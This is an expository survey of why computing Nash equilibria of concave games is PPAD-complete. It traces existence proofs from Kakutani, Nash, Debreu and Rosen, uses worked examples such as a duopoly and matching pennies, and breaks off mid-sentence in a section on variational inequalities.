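# The computational complexity of Nash equilibria in concave games and of Kakutani fixed points

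## What it means to compute an equilibrium of a concave game

In a concave game, several players each pick a point from a convex set, and each receives a payoff that depends on all the picks. When the other players' picks are fixed, a player's payoff is a concave function of that player's own pick, so a player who cannot improve by a small step cannot improve by a large one either. Examples include firms deciding how much to produce and card players randomising over finitely many moves.

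Gérard Debreu and J. B. Rosen developed the theory of concave games in the 1950s and 1960s. In 1965, Rosen proved that every concave game has an equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own. His proof uses Kakutani's fixed point theorem, which guarantees that a fixed point exists but gives no fast way to find it. Papadimitriou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Zampetakis (2022) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Multi-player Concave Games and Kakutani Fixed Points* that finding an approximate equilibrium is, in general, complete for the complexity class PPAD.

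### Players, payoffs and equilibria

Take n players. Player i chooses a vector xᵢ from a set that is convex (it contains the whole segment between any two of its points) and compact (closed and bounded). The payoff uᵢ is a continuous function of everybody's choices. Write x₋ᵢ for the choices of all players except i. Concavity in one's own choice means that for any two choices xᵢ and yᵢ and any λ between 0 and 1,

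uᵢ(λxᵢ + (1−λ)yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) ≥ λuᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) + (1−λ)uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ).

The payoff from a weighted average of two choices is therefore at least the same weighted average of their payoffs. The condition does not restrict how uᵢ varies with the other players' choices. Each player's optimisation problem is easy, but it changes whenever another player changes their choice. Rosen's version also allowed constraints that link the players' choices.

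A Nash equilibrium, or simply an equilibrium, is a choice of strategies x*, one for each player, such that uᵢ(x*) ≥ uᵢ(yᵢ, x*₋ᵢ) for every player i and every alternative yᵢ available to that player. An ε-approximate equilibrium requires only that no player can gain more than ε by deviating alone.

In a simple example of a concave game, firm 1 produces x₁ units and firm 2 produces x₂, each with a capacity of 6. The market price is 12 − x₁ − x₂ and production costs nothing, so the payoffs are x₁(12 − x₁ − x₂) and x₂(12 − x₁ − x₂). As a function of x₁ alone, firm 1's payoff is a downward parabola, so it is concave. Setting its slope 12 − 2x₁ − x₂ to zero gives firm 1's best response, (12 − x₂)/2. By symmetry, firm 2's is (12 − x₁)/2. The only pair in which each choice is a best response to the other is (4, 4), where each firm earns 16.

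Both firms would earn more at (3, 3), where each gets 18, but firm 1 could then earn 20.25 by raising its output to 4.5. So (3, 3) is only a 2.25-approximate equilibrium. In general, a firm whose output is at distance d from its best response can gain exactly d² by switching to it. At (4.1, 4.1), the best response is 3.95, so each firm can gain 0.15² = 0.0225.

In this game both outputs must lie within 2√ε of 4, so they are close to 4 when ε is small. The definition does not guarantee this in general. For example, a single player with payoff −x²/1000 on the interval from −1 to 1 does best at 0, but every point of the interval is a 0.001-approximate equilibrium.

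### Why finite games are concave games

Most of game theory starts instead from the normal-form game, in which each player has finitely many actions and a table lists the payoffs for every combination of actions. A two-player normal-form game is also called a bimatrix game. *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) gives the stag hunt as an example. Two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. If both hunt the stag, each earns 8. A hunter who chooses the hare earns 1 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone earns 0.

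Players can randomise over a list of actions, which makes their set of choices convex even though the list is not. Let the hunters choose the stag with probabilities p and q. The first hunter's expected payoff is 8pq + (1 − p), or 1 + p(8q − 1). For fixed q this is a straight line in p, so it satisfies the concavity inequality with equality. The probability p lies in the interval [0, 1], which is convex and compact. So the stag hunt with randomisation is a concave game.

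The same works for any table. A player with k actions chooses a mixed strategy, which is a list of k non-negative probabilities that sum to 1, and the set of mixed strategies is convex and compact. The expected payoff is the sum of the table's entries, each multiplied by the probabilities of the actions that lead to it. Every product contains exactly one of player i's probabilities, so the sum is linear in player i's mixed strategy. Nash's theorem of 1950, that every normal-form game has an equilibrium in mixed strategies, is therefore a special case of Rosen's. Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that concave games also inherit hardness directly from normal-form games, and they focus on showing that the hardness remains when every player always has a unique best response.

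The two examples differ on that last condition. The stag hunt has three equilibria: both hunters go for the stag, both go for the hare, or each picks the stag with probability 1/8. When q = 1/8, the slope 8q − 1 is zero, so every p is a best response. A linear payoff can therefore have a whole set of best responses, whereas the parabola in the two-firm example has only one.

### Measuring difficulty when a solution always exists

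Complexity theory measures an algorithm's running time against the size of its input in bits. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if it takes fewer steps than some fixed power of that size. The input for a normal-form game is its payoff table, which has 20,000 entries for two players with 100 actions each. A concave game has payoff functions instead, and these need a finite description. Papadimitriou and colleagues allow either a list of monomials (for firm 1, the terms 12x₁, −x₁² and −x₁x₂) or a circuit, a small program made of arithmetic gates, that returns the payoff and its slope at any point.

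The output must also be finite. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) notes that some three-player games with whole-number payoffs have only one equilibrium, and every probability in it is irrational. An algorithm cannot write out all the digits of such an equilibrium. The standard problem therefore takes a game and an ε as input and accepts any ε-approximate equilibrium as output. Computing exact equilibria leads to a different complexity class, FIXP.

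Computing an equilibrium of a concave game is a search problem. A search problem is a relation between inputs and solutions, and the task is to find a solution for a given input. FNP contains the search problems whose solutions have length polynomial in the input size and can be checked in polynomial time. TFNP contains the problems in FNP that are total, meaning that every input has a solution. Approximate equilibria of normal-form games are easy to check because each player's payoff is linear in their own mixed strategy, so it is largest at one of finitely many pure actions. Checking an approximate equilibrium of a concave game requires solving a concave maximisation problem for each player, which standard methods do to high accuracy in polynomial time.

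A circuit in the input may compute a function that is not concave, and then an equilibrium need not exist. To keep such a problem total, theorists also accept proof that the function is not concave as an answer. For payoffs in explicit form, Papadimitriou and colleagues accept two choices of one player, a choice for the others, and a λ at which the concavity inequality fails.

The usual way to argue that a problem is intractable is to show that it is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose "yes" answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. The standard example is SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a given logical formula. This approach fails for total problems, by an argument that Goldberg credits to Nimrod Megiddo. If SAT reduced to equilibrium search, one fast procedure would turn any formula into a game, and another would determine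 from any equilibrium of that game whether the formula is satisfiable. The game built from an unsatisfiable formula would have an equilibrium, because every game does. That equilibrium would serve as a short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable, since anyone could check that it is an equilibrium and run the second procedure on it. Every unsatisfiable formula would then have such a proof, which means NP = coNP. Goldberg writes that complexity theorists consider this almost as unlikely as P = NP.

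The argument requires that a solution always exists and can be checked quickly. A shortest tour through a set of cities always exists and is NP-hard to find, but nobody knows a quick way to check that a tour is the shortest. An equilibrium of a bimatrix game that gives the players at least a given payoff may not exist, and deciding whether one does is NP-complete. Finding any one equilibrium meets both requirements, so it is not NP-hard unless NP = coNP.

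### End-of-a-Line and PPAD

Total problems can be compared through reductions. A problem X reduces to a problem Y if there are polynomial-time functions f and g such that f turns any input x of X into an input f(x) of Y, and g turns any solution for f(x) into a solution for x. A fast algorithm for Y then yields a fast algorithm for X, so Y is at least as hard as X. In 1994, Christos Papadimitriou proposed sorting total problems by the reason their solutions exist and representing each reason by one model problem.

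The model problem for equilibria is End-of-a-Line. Its input consists of two circuits, S for successor and P for predecessor, which each map strings of n bits to strings of n bits. They describe a directed graph whose vertices are all 2ⁿ strings. An arrow runs from v to a different vertex w exactly when S(v) = w and P(w) = v, so each vertex has at most one arrow coming in and one going out. Such a graph can contain only lines, loops and isolated points. The string of all zeros has no arrow coming in and counts as the known end. The task is to find another end of a line, whether a start or a finish. A graph with n = 3 might look like this:

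```
000 → 101 → 011 → 110
111 → 010
001 ⇄ 100
```

The solutions are 110, 111 and 010. The two strings in the loop are not ends, and 000 does not count because it was given. A solution must exist because each line has two ends. The total number of ends is therefore even, so there is at least one besides 000.

With eight vertices, anyone can follow the arrows from 000. With n = 100, the circuits may still fit on a few pages, but the line may run through a sizeable part of about 10³⁰ vertices. Each step is easy to compute, but there is no evident shortcut to the far end. The solver doesn't have to reach the end of the line that starts at zero, since any other end will do.

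PPAD, short for "polynomial parity argument on directed graphs", is the class of search problems in TFNP that reduce to End-of-a-Line. A problem is PPAD-complete if it belongs to PPAD and every problem in PPAD reduces to it. Farina's lecture notes, *PPAD-completeness of Nash equilibria (Part I)*, show how the lines arise in the search for a fixed point. One divides the space into small cells and colours each corner by the direction in which a continuous function moves it. Neighbouring cells are linked when their shared side has two particular colours. These links form lines, and every end except the known one is a cell close to a fixed point. Equilibria are fixed points of suitable maps, so finding them has the same form.

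### What PPAD-completeness is evidence of

A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would yield one for every problem in PPAD, including computing approximate fixed points of continuous functions and approximate market equilibria. Nobody has found such an algorithm, so completeness is a reason to expect that none exists. Researchers routinely argue on that basis. For instance, *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) conjectures that if every game had a tractable dynamic that converges to equilibrium, then P = PPAD, a conclusion meant to strike readers as hard to believe.

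PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of hardness than NP-hardness. If P = NP, all of PPAD is easy, but PPAD could be easy even if P ≠ NP. Goldberg acknowledged this in 2011 and added that only a handful of PPAD-complete problems were then known, compared with thousands of NP-complete ones. He still took completeness seriously because End-of-a-Line involves unrestricted circuits, which seem hard to analyse by any fast method. An unconditional proof that PPAD is hard would also prove P ≠ NP. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) shows that this question was still open in December 2026.

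A second kind of evidence that PPAD is hard comes from cryptography, where results show that it is hard if certain codes are secure. An early result, by Abbott, Kane and Valiant in 2004, relied on virtual black-box obfuscation, an assumption about scrambling programs that Hollender (2021), in *Structural Results for Total Search Complexity Classes with Applications to Game Theory*, considers unlikely to hold. In 2015 Bitansky, Paneth and Rosen instead used indistinguishability obfuscation, a less extreme assumption of the same sort, though still a strong one. Batziou, Hollender and colleagues (2026), in *No Polynomial-Time Algorithm For Tarski Fixed Points Unless Cryptographic Assumptions Fail*, list the assumptions used since, several of them far more standard. One is learning with errors (LWE), the assumption that linear equations containing small random mistakes are hard to solve. *PPAD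 is as Hard as LWE and Iterated Squaring* (2022) combined LWE with the assumption that a long chain of squarings modulo a large number has no shortcut. Chen, Freitag and colleagues (2025), in *Unambiguous SNARGs for P from LWE with Applications to PPAD Hardness*, replaced the squaring assumption with a widely believed one from complexity theory.

In *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model*, Fleming, Göös and colleagues (2026) worked in an idealised setting where everyone can query one shared random function. Without any unproved assumption, they constructed random PPAD problems that any solver making polynomially many queries almost always fails to solve. This hardness may not survive when a concrete function replaces the random one. It is also unknown whether one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, suffice by themselves to make PPAD hard.

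PPAD-completeness describes the worst case over a class of games. Some games in the class can be easy to solve. The two-firm game, for example, can be solved with two linear equations even though it belongs to a PPAD-complete class.

### Three meanings of "approximate"

The problem depends on how small ε may be relative to the size of the game. This comparison requires payoffs on a common scale, usually from 0 to 1. The two firms' payoffs lie between 0 and 36, so a gain of 0.0225 becomes 0.000625 on that scale.

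In the most demanding version, the input contains ε in binary. Writing down 2⁻¹⁰⁰ takes only about a hundred bits, so ε may be exponentially small, and a polynomial-time algorithm must finish in time polynomial in log(1/ε). Some games allow this. If both firms start at 0 and repeatedly switch to their best responses, their outputs run through 6, 3, 4.5 and 3.75, and the distance to the equilibrium output of 4 halves each round, so each further binary digit takes one more round. With the division into cells, by contrast, Farina notes that the number of cells per side grows like 1/ε, which is exponential in the number of bits needed to write ε.

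A milder version lets ε shrink only like one over a polynomial in the size of the game, so an algorithm may take time polynomial in 1/ε. Exhaustive search then suffices if the number of variables is fixed and payoffs do not change too steeply. A grid of width 0.001 over the two firms' choices has 36 million cells, which is large but manageable, and a grid ten times finer has a hundred times as many. But the number of cells is exponential in the number of variables, which in a bimatrix game grows with the number of actions. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng proved the first hardness result for two players in 2006, for exponentially small ε, and a result for polynomially small ε followed the same year. The second result is stronger because it shows that even the easier task, with larger ε, is hard. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) state in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with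 Constantly Many Players* that the problem is PPAD-complete at inverse-polynomial accuracy.

Finally, ε may be a constant such as 0.01, however large the game. The difficulty then depends on the number of players. *The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) cites Aviad Rubinstein's proof that, for some constant ε, finding an approximate equilibrium is still PPAD-complete in games on a network where each player has two actions and interacts with at most three others. For two players with n actions each, an algorithm of Lipton, Markakis and Mehta takes roughly n^(log n) steps at any constant ε, which is more than any polynomial but far less than exponential. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (Rubinstein, 2016) shows that this running time is essentially optimal for some constant ε, provided that solving End-of-a-Line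 takes nearly exponential time.

That proviso is the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD. The original hypothesis concerns SAT, and recent preprints by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude report faster SAT algorithms that would refute it. Deng and colleagues note that the reported savings in the exponent are only polylogarithmic, which the PPAD version already allows for. They also cite the best polynomial-time guarantee for two players, an ε of about 0.3095, which is far above the small unspecified constant in Rubinstein's theorem.

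## From Kakutani to Rosen: proofs that an equilibrium exists, 1941-1965

An equilibrium is a fixed point of the map that replaces each player's choice with a best response to the others' current choices. In the two-firm game, the map takes (x₁, x₂) to ((12 − x₂)/2, (12 − x₁)/2) and leaves only (4, 4) unchanged. Nash, Debreu and Rosen all proved that equilibria exist by showing that such fixed points exist.

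The basic tool is Brouwer's fixed point theorem of 1911. If D is a nonempty, compact, convex subset of Euclidean space and f is a continuous map from D into itself, then f(x) = x for some x in D. On the interval [0, 1], this holds because the graph of f starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it, so it must meet the diagonal. The hypotheses all matter. The map x + 1 has no fixed point on the real line, which is unbounded, and a quarter turn has none on a circle, which is not convex. The map of [0, 1] that takes every x up to 1/2 to 1, and every larger x to 0, has no fixed point because it is discontinuous and its graph jumps over the diagonal.

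### Best responses that are sets

Brouwer's theorem covers the two firms because each has exactly one best response, which varies continuously. Best responses in matching pennies don't have this property. Two players each show a coin. The matcher wins 1 if the coins agree and loses 1 if they differ, and the mismatcher's payoff is the negative of the matcher's. If the matcher shows heads with probability x and the mismatcher with probability y, the matcher's expected payoff is (2x − 1)(2y − 1).

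For fixed y this is a straight line in x with slope 2(2y − 1). The matcher's best response is therefore x = 1 when y > 1/2 and x = 0 when y < 1/2. When y = 1/2 the slope is zero, so every x in [0, 1] is a best response. The mismatcher's best response is y = 0 when x > 1/2, y = 1 when x < 1/2, and any y in [0, 1] when x = 1/2.

Both players' best-response graphs lie in a square, with x on the horizontal axis and y on the vertical axis. The matcher's graph goes up the left edge to half height, across the middle, and up the right edge. The mismatcher's graph goes along the top edge to the midpoint, down to the bottom edge, and along it to the right. The graphs cross only at (1/2, 1/2), which is the equilibrium.

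That crossing lies on the two stretches where the set of best responses is a whole interval. A tie-breaking rule such as "show heads when indifferent" would leave a single best response in each case, but it would also remove those stretches, and the graphs would no longer meet. So the proof has to use the full best-response correspondence, which maps the others' choices to the set of all best responses.

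### Kakutani's theorem

John von Neumann proved a lemma in 1937 for a model of economic growth, and Shizuo Kakutani recast it in 1941 as a fixed point theorem. Debreu (1975), in *Four Aspects of the Mathematical Theory of Economic Equilibrium*, calls it the most powerful tool for existence proofs in economics. It concerns a correspondence F that assigns to each point x of a set X a subset F(x) of X:

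*Let X be a nonempty, compact, convex subset of Euclidean space. If F is upper semicontinuous and every F(x) is nonempty, convex and compact, then some x\* lies in F(x\*).*

Upper semicontinuity at a point x₀ means that any open set containing F(x₀) also contains F(x) for all x close enough to x₀. The set may suddenly become larger at x₀, as the matcher's best response does at y = 1/2, but points of F(x) cannot converge to a point outside F(x₀) as x → x₀. When X and all the sets F(x) are compact, the condition is equivalent to F having a closed graph, meaning that if xₖ → x, yₖ → y and each yₖ lies in F(xₖ), then y lies in F(x). Lower semicontinuity at x₀ means that any open set that meets F(x₀) also meets F(x) for all x close enough to x₀, so the set cannot suddenly become larger at x₀. The matcher's best response is not lower semicontinuous at y = 1/2, because 0.3 is a best response there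 but no point near 0.3 is a best response at y = 0.49 or y = 0.51.

To see why the values must be convex, take X = [0, 1] and let F(x) be {1} for x < 1/2, {0} for x > 1/2, and {0, 1} at x = 1/2. The graph is closed and every value is nonempty and compact, but no x lies in F(x), because 1/2 is neither 0 nor 1. Replacing F(1/2) with the whole interval [0, 1] makes every value convex and creates a fixed point at 1/2.

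In a concave game, the best-response map has the convex values that Kakutani's theorem requires because the payoffs are concave. If two choices both maximize a player's payoff, any weighted average of them gives at least that payoff, so it is also a best response.

### Nash's two proofs

The existence proof in Nash (1950), *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, takes little more than a page. One combination of mixed strategies "counters" another if each player's strategy in the first is a best response to the other players' strategies in the second. An equilibrium is a combination that counters itself. The set of combinations that counter a given one is convex because expected payoffs are linear in each player's own probabilities. The graph of the countering relation is closed because payoffs are continuous. If Qₖ counters Pₖ for every k, no player has a better reply to Pₖ than the one in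 Qₖ, and that inequality still holds in the limit. Kakutani's theorem then gives an equilibrium. In a footnote, Nash thanks David Gale for suggesting the theorem.

A year later, in *Non-Cooperative Games*, Nash (1951) replaced this proof with one based on Brouwer's theorem and called the new proof "a considerable improvement". It constructs an explicit continuous map. For each player i and pure action a, let gᵢₐ be the amount i would gain by switching to a, or zero if switching would not help. The map adds gᵢₐ to the probability of each action a and then divides by 1 + Σₐ gᵢₐ, so that player i's probabilities again sum to 1.

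Every equilibrium is a fixed point, since all the gains are zero there. Conversely, suppose the map leaves a combination unchanged. Among the actions that player i uses, the least profitable one earns no more than i's average payoff, so its gain is zero and the map only divides its probability by 1 + Σₐ gᵢₐ. The probability can stay the same only if that divisor is 1, so none of i's actions offers a gain.

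The map is easy to compute, but repeating it need not lead to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, the point (0.51, 0.5) is 0.01 from the equilibrium. The matcher is indifferent there and does not change strategy. The mismatcher would gain 0.02 by always showing tails, so y, the mismatcher's probability of showing heads, falls to 0.5/1.02, or about 0.49. The new point is about 0.014 from the equilibrium. Close to the equilibrium, each further step also multiplies the distance by roughly √2, so play spirals outwards.

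Nash's construction also requires a finite list of actions, because it sums the gains over them. A firm that can choose any output between 0 and 6 has infinitely many actions, and the proofs for general concave games again used Kakutani's theorem.

### Debreu: when others limit what a player may choose

In Nash's games, the strategies available to a player don't depend on what the others do. Debreu (1952), in *A social equilibrium existence theorem*, allowed each agent's available actions to depend on the actions of all the others, as when prices and wages determine which baskets of goods a shopper can afford. In an equilibrium, each agent's action is available given what the others do, and no agent prefers another available action.

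Papadimitriou and colleagues credit this theorem to Arrow and Debreu, but Debreu was the sole author. Two years later, Arrow and Debreu (1954) used a special case of it in *Existence of an Equilibrium for a Competitive Economy* to prove that market equilibria exist. They note that Debreu had stated the general theorem for contractible polyhedra, a class that includes the compact convex sets.

Dasgupta and Maskin (2015), in *Debreu's social equilibrium existence theorem*, set out the convex version. Each player's overall strategy set is compact and convex. Payoffs are continuous and are quasi-concave in the player's own choice, meaning that a mixture of two choices gives a payoff at least as high as the worse of the two. Quasi-concavity is weaker than concavity but still makes the set of best responses convex. The correspondence from the others' choices to a player's available choices has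 nonempty convex values and is both upper and lower semicontinuous.

The new condition was lower semicontinuity, and without it an equilibrium may not exist. Suppose Ann chooses s in [0, 1] to be as close as possible to Bob's choice t, and Bob wants t to be as large as possible. Bob may pick any t in [0, 1] if s = 0, but only t = 0 if s > 0. If Ann picks 0, Bob picks 1, and Ann would rather have picked 1. If she picks anything positive, Bob must pick 0, and she would rather have picked 0. So there is no equilibrium, even though all the other conditions hold, because Bob's options suddenly expand at s = 0. Geanakoplos, in *Kenneth Arrow's Contributions to General Equilibrium*, notes that demand in a market can jump in a similar way when a consumer's income and a price reach zero together, and that Arrow and Debreu had to rule this out by assumption.

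Debreu's argument shows that best responses have a closed graph. Suppose the others' choices converge to a limit, and player i's best responses converge to b. Upper semicontinuity makes b available in the limit. If some available c were strictly better than b, lower semicontinuity would provide choices cₖ, each available at step k, that converge to c. By continuity, cₖ would eventually be strictly better than player i's best response at step k, which is impossible.

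Claude Berge's maximum theorem generalises this. Let f(a, b) be a continuous function, and let g be a correspondence with nonempty compact values that is both upper and lower semicontinuous. Then the maximum of f(a, b) over b in g(a) varies continuously with a, and the set of maximisers is nonempty, compact and upper semicontinuous in a. This set need not be lower semicontinuous in a, as the best responses in matching pennies show.

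### Rosen: one maximisation for all players

Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, also let constraints link the players' choices. The permitted joint choices form a nonempty, compact, convex set S, and player i may pick any xᵢ that keeps the joint choice in S. If nothing links the players, S is the product of their separate sets. The existence proof combines all the players' best-response problems into one.

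1. For two joint choices x and y in S, define φ(x, y) = Σᵢ uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ). Each term is the payoff player i would get by switching alone from xᵢ to yᵢ while everybody else stays at x. The function φ is continuous, and it is concave in y because each uᵢ is concave in player i's own choice.
2. Let F(x) be the set of all y in S that maximise φ(x, y).
3. Apply Berge's theorem. The set S over which y ranges does not change with x, so both semicontinuity conditions on the constraint hold automatically. Hence F is upper semicontinuous with nonempty compact values. Concavity of φ in y makes the values convex.
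4. By Kakutani's theorem, some x* lies in F(x*).
5. Suppose player i could gain by moving alone from x*ᵢ to some permitted zᵢ. Let y be x* with only that one choice replaced. Then y is in S, and φ(x*, y) − φ(x*, x*) = uᵢ(zᵢ, x*₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(x*) > 0, because the terms of all the other players cancel. This contradicts the choice of x* as a maximiser of φ(x*, ·). So x* is an equilibrium.

For the two firms, φ(x, y) = y₁(12 − y₁ − x₂) + y₂(12 − x₁ − y₂). When x = (3, 3), φ is largest at y = (4.5, 4.5), where it equals 40.5, compared with 36 at y = (3, 3). The difference is 4.5 because each firm could gain 2.25 by deviating alone. When x = (4, 4), the difference is zero.

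Rosen needs concave payoffs for step 3, whereas Debreu needed only quasi-concave ones. A sum of quasi-concave functions need not be quasi-concave, so with linked constraints the maximisers of φ might not form a convex set. In return, Rosen does not have to check how each player's available choices vary with the other players' choices. When the constraints link the players, every fixed point of F is an equilibrium, but an equilibrium can fail to be a fixed point of F. Rosen also gave a condition under which the equilibrium is unique.

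### From Brouwer to Kakutani, and where the algorithm stops

Kakutani's theorem follows from Brouwer's by an argument that resembles a computation. Suppose first that X is a simplex, the higher-dimensional version of a triangle. Cut it into small simplices. At each corner v of the subdivision, choose any point f(v) of F(v), and extend f to the inside of each small simplex by linear interpolation. If x is the weighted average Σⱼ λⱼvⱼ of the corners of the small simplex containing it, then f(x) = Σⱼ λⱼf(vⱼ). This f is a continuous map from X into itself, so by Brouwer's theorem it has a fixed point x = Σⱼ λⱼf(vⱼ).

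The proof repeats this with ever finer subdivisions. By compactness, some subsequence of the fixed points converges to a point x*, and the weights and selected points converge along it too. The corners around each fixed point also converge to x*, because their distance from it shrinks to zero. Since F has a closed graph, the limit of each selected point lies in F(x*). So x* is a weighted average of points in F(x*), and since F(x*) is convex, it contains x*. For a general compact convex X, the proof places X inside a simplex and maps each point of the simplex to the nearest point of X before applying F.

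Several of these steps do not provide an efficient algorithm. Selecting a point of F(v) may require solving an optimisation problem. Finding a fixed point of the interpolated map means searching through coloured cells, and Sperner's lemma guarantees that the search succeeds but not that it is quick. Compactness guarantees a convergent subsequence but does not identify one or show how fine the subdivision must be.

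This last gap can be serious even in one dimension. Let F(x) be {1} below 0.45, {0} above it, and [0, 1] at 0.45 itself, which is the only fixed point. On a grid of width 0.1, the interpolated map falls from 1 at 0.4 to 0 at 0.5 and has its fixed point at 5/11, about 0.4545. But F(5/11) is {0}, which is more than 0.45 away from 5/11. Finer grids bring the computed point x closer to 0.45, but unless x is exactly 0.45, it is still at least 0.45 away from F(x). Kakutani's hypotheses allow such jumps, so they give no way to bound this error from the width of the grid.

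Economists nevertheless built algorithms on this kind of subdivision. Debreu told the 1974 International Congress of Mathematicians that Herbert Scarf had found approximate fixed points of correspondences by moving from cell to neighbouring cell, and that Curtis Eaves had then made it possible to refine the grid along the way. With ten commodities and each edge of the price simplex divided into 100 parts, the grid has about four trillion points. Debreu reported that a version of the method rarely needed more than 2,000 steps to compute price equilibria on such a grid, and usually took under 15 seconds on an IBM 370. These figures describe the examples people had tried and do not bound the worst case.

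### Geanakoplos's return to Brouwer

John Geanakoplos was an undergraduate in Scarf's lectures in 1974 when he first wondered whether one could do without Kakutani's theorem. He showed how in *Nash and Walras equilibrium via Brouwer* (Geanakoplos, 2003), by replacing full optimisation with what he calls "satisficing improvement". In a concave game with separate choice sets, player i moves from xᵢ to the choice yᵢ that maximises uᵢ(yᵢ, x₋ᵢ) − ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖². The penalty for moving makes the maximiser unique, and by Berge's theorem it varies continuously with x, so Brouwer's theorem applies.

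A fixed point of this map is an equilibrium of the original game, which has no penalty. Suppose instead that player i could gain h > 0 in the original game by moving a distance d from the fixed point. By concavity, moving a fraction t of the way gains at least th, while the penalty is t²d². For small t the gain exceeds the penalty, so the player would move, and the point would not be fixed. In matching pennies, a matcher at x = 0.2 who faces y = 0.6 moves to 0.4 rather than all the way to 1. If y = 1/2, the matcher stays at 0.2, so indifference no longer produces an interval of best responses.

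Finding approximate Brouwer fixed points is in PPAD, but Papadimitriou and colleagues point out that this does not settle the complexity of concave games, because the map requires an exact optimisation step that is not computationally efficient. The exact maximiser can be irrational even when the payoff is simple. For a single player with payoff 2y − y³/3 on [0, 2], for example, the map sends 0 to √3 − 1. A proof of membership in PPAD has to control the errors from rounding such numbers. Berge's theorem guarantees continuity but does not bound how fast the maximiser can move, so Papadimitriou and colleagues proved a Lipschitz version that does.

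## Rosen's uniqueness condition and games solvable in polynomial time, from 1965

The stag hunt has several equilibria, and so can a concave game in which every best response is unique. Suppose two players each choose a number between −1 and 1, with payoffs −x₁²/2 + 2x₁x₂ and −x₂²/2 + 2x₁x₂. Each payoff is strictly concave in the player's own choice, and each player's best response is twice the other's choice, cut off at −1 and 1. The equilibria are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). Rosen's uniqueness condition guarantees that a concave game has only one equilibrium. A weaker form of the condition, monotonicity, is enough for a polynomial-time algorithm.

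### Diagonal strict concavity

Assume that the payoffs are differentiable and that no constraint links the players' choices. Let ∇ᵢuᵢ(x) be the gradient of player i's payoff with respect to player i's own choice. The pseudo-gradient g(x) stacks these gradients into one vector. It is usually not the gradient of any single function, because each part comes from a different payoff. Rosen gave each player a positive weight rᵢ and worked with

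g_r(x) = (r₁∇₁u₁(x), …, rₙ∇ₙuₙ(x)).

A game is diagonally strictly concave if, for some choice of positive weights,

(g_r(x) − g_r(y))·(x − y) < 0 for all distinct joint choices x and y.

With one player, this is ordinary strict concavity, so the slope of the payoff falls as the choice increases. With several players, one player's slope may rise as long as the weighted total over all players falls.

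Let J_r(x) be the Jacobian of g_r, the matrix of its partial derivatives. Rosen showed that his condition holds if J_r(x) + J_r(x)ᵀ is negative definite at every x, meaning that all its eigenvalues are negative. For the two firms with equal weights, the pseudo-gradient is (12 − 2x₁ − x₂, 12 − x₁ − 2x₂), and its Jacobian has rows (−2, −1) and (−1, −2) everywhere. This matrix is symmetric, with eigenvalues −1, in the direction (1, −1), and −3, in the direction (1, 1), so the game passes the test.

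Concavity prevents the diagonal entries of the Jacobian, which measure how a player's slope responds to that player's own choice, from being positive. It does not restrict the other entries, which measure how the slope responds to the other players' choices. In the game with three equilibria, the Jacobian has rows (−1, 2) and (2, −1), and one of its eigenvalues is +1. J_r + J_rᵀ has a positive eigenvalue for all positive weights, because its determinant, 4r₁r₂ − 4(r₁ + r₂)², is always negative.

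Weights help when one player influences the other much more than the reverse. In a game with payoffs −x₁²/2 + 4x₁x₂ and −x₂²/2, equal weights give J_r + J_rᵀ the rows (−2, 4) and (4, −2). This matrix has an eigenvalue of +2, so the game fails the test. With weights 1 and 5, the rows are (−2, 4) and (4, −10). The determinant is +4 and the diagonal is negative, so the matrix is negative definite and the game passes. *Small-Gain Nash* (2025) relates the search for suitable positive weights to the theory of diagonal stability of matrices.

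Economists and engineers still use Rosen's condition to prove uniqueness. *The Game of Marginal Utilities* (2026) verifies it with all weights equal to one. *Generalising Diagonal Strict Concavity Property for Uniqueness of Nash Equilibrium* (Altman, Hanawal and Sundaresan, 2016) extends it to additional concave games.

### One equilibrium and a path to it

The uniqueness proof compares two supposed equilibria x and y. At x, player i cannot gain by moving slightly towards yᵢ, so ∇ᵢuᵢ(x)·(yᵢ − xᵢ) ≤ 0. At y, player i cannot gain by moving slightly towards xᵢ, so ∇ᵢuᵢ(y)·(xᵢ − yᵢ) ≤ 0. Multiplying both inequalities by rᵢ and summing over all players gives (g_r(x) − g_r(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0. If x and y are different, this contradicts diagonal strict concavity.

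Rosen also described how players might reach the equilibrium x*. Each player's choice moves with velocity rᵢ∇ᵢuᵢ(x), except that a player at the edge of the permitted set drops any part of the movement that would leave it. Half the squared distance to x* then changes at a rate of at most g_r(x)·(x − x*). Diagonal strict concavity makes this smaller than g_r(x*)·(x − x*), which is at most zero because x* is an equilibrium. The players therefore keep getting closer to x* and converge to it from any starting point.

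When the two firms have equal weights, the difference between their outputs shrinks like e^(−t), and the gap between their total output and 8 shrinks like e^(−3t). In discrete time, a gradient step of size 1/2 is the same as a round of best responses, which halves the distance to (4, 4). *Learning with minimal information in continuous games* (2018) proves that a different learning procedure also converges, with probability 1, to the unique equilibrium of any game that satisfies Rosen's condition.

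Matching pennies narrowly fails the condition. If a and b are the amounts by which the two players' probabilities of heads exceed 1/2, the payoffs are 4ab and −4ab. With equal weights, the velocity (4b, −4a) is always perpendicular to (a, b), so the players circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance.

To include such games, theorists weaken the strict inequality. Let G(x) = −g(x) be the negated pseudo-gradient. A concave game is monotone if (G(x) − G(y))·(x − y) ≥ 0 for all x and y. Matching pennies satisfies this with equality. A game is also monotone if every player's gradient comes from the same concave potential function. Monotone games may have many equilibria. For example, if all payoffs are constant, every joint choice is an equilibrium.

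### Equilibria as solutions of a variational inequality

Let X be the set of all joint choices. The variational inequality for G and X asks for a point x* in X such that

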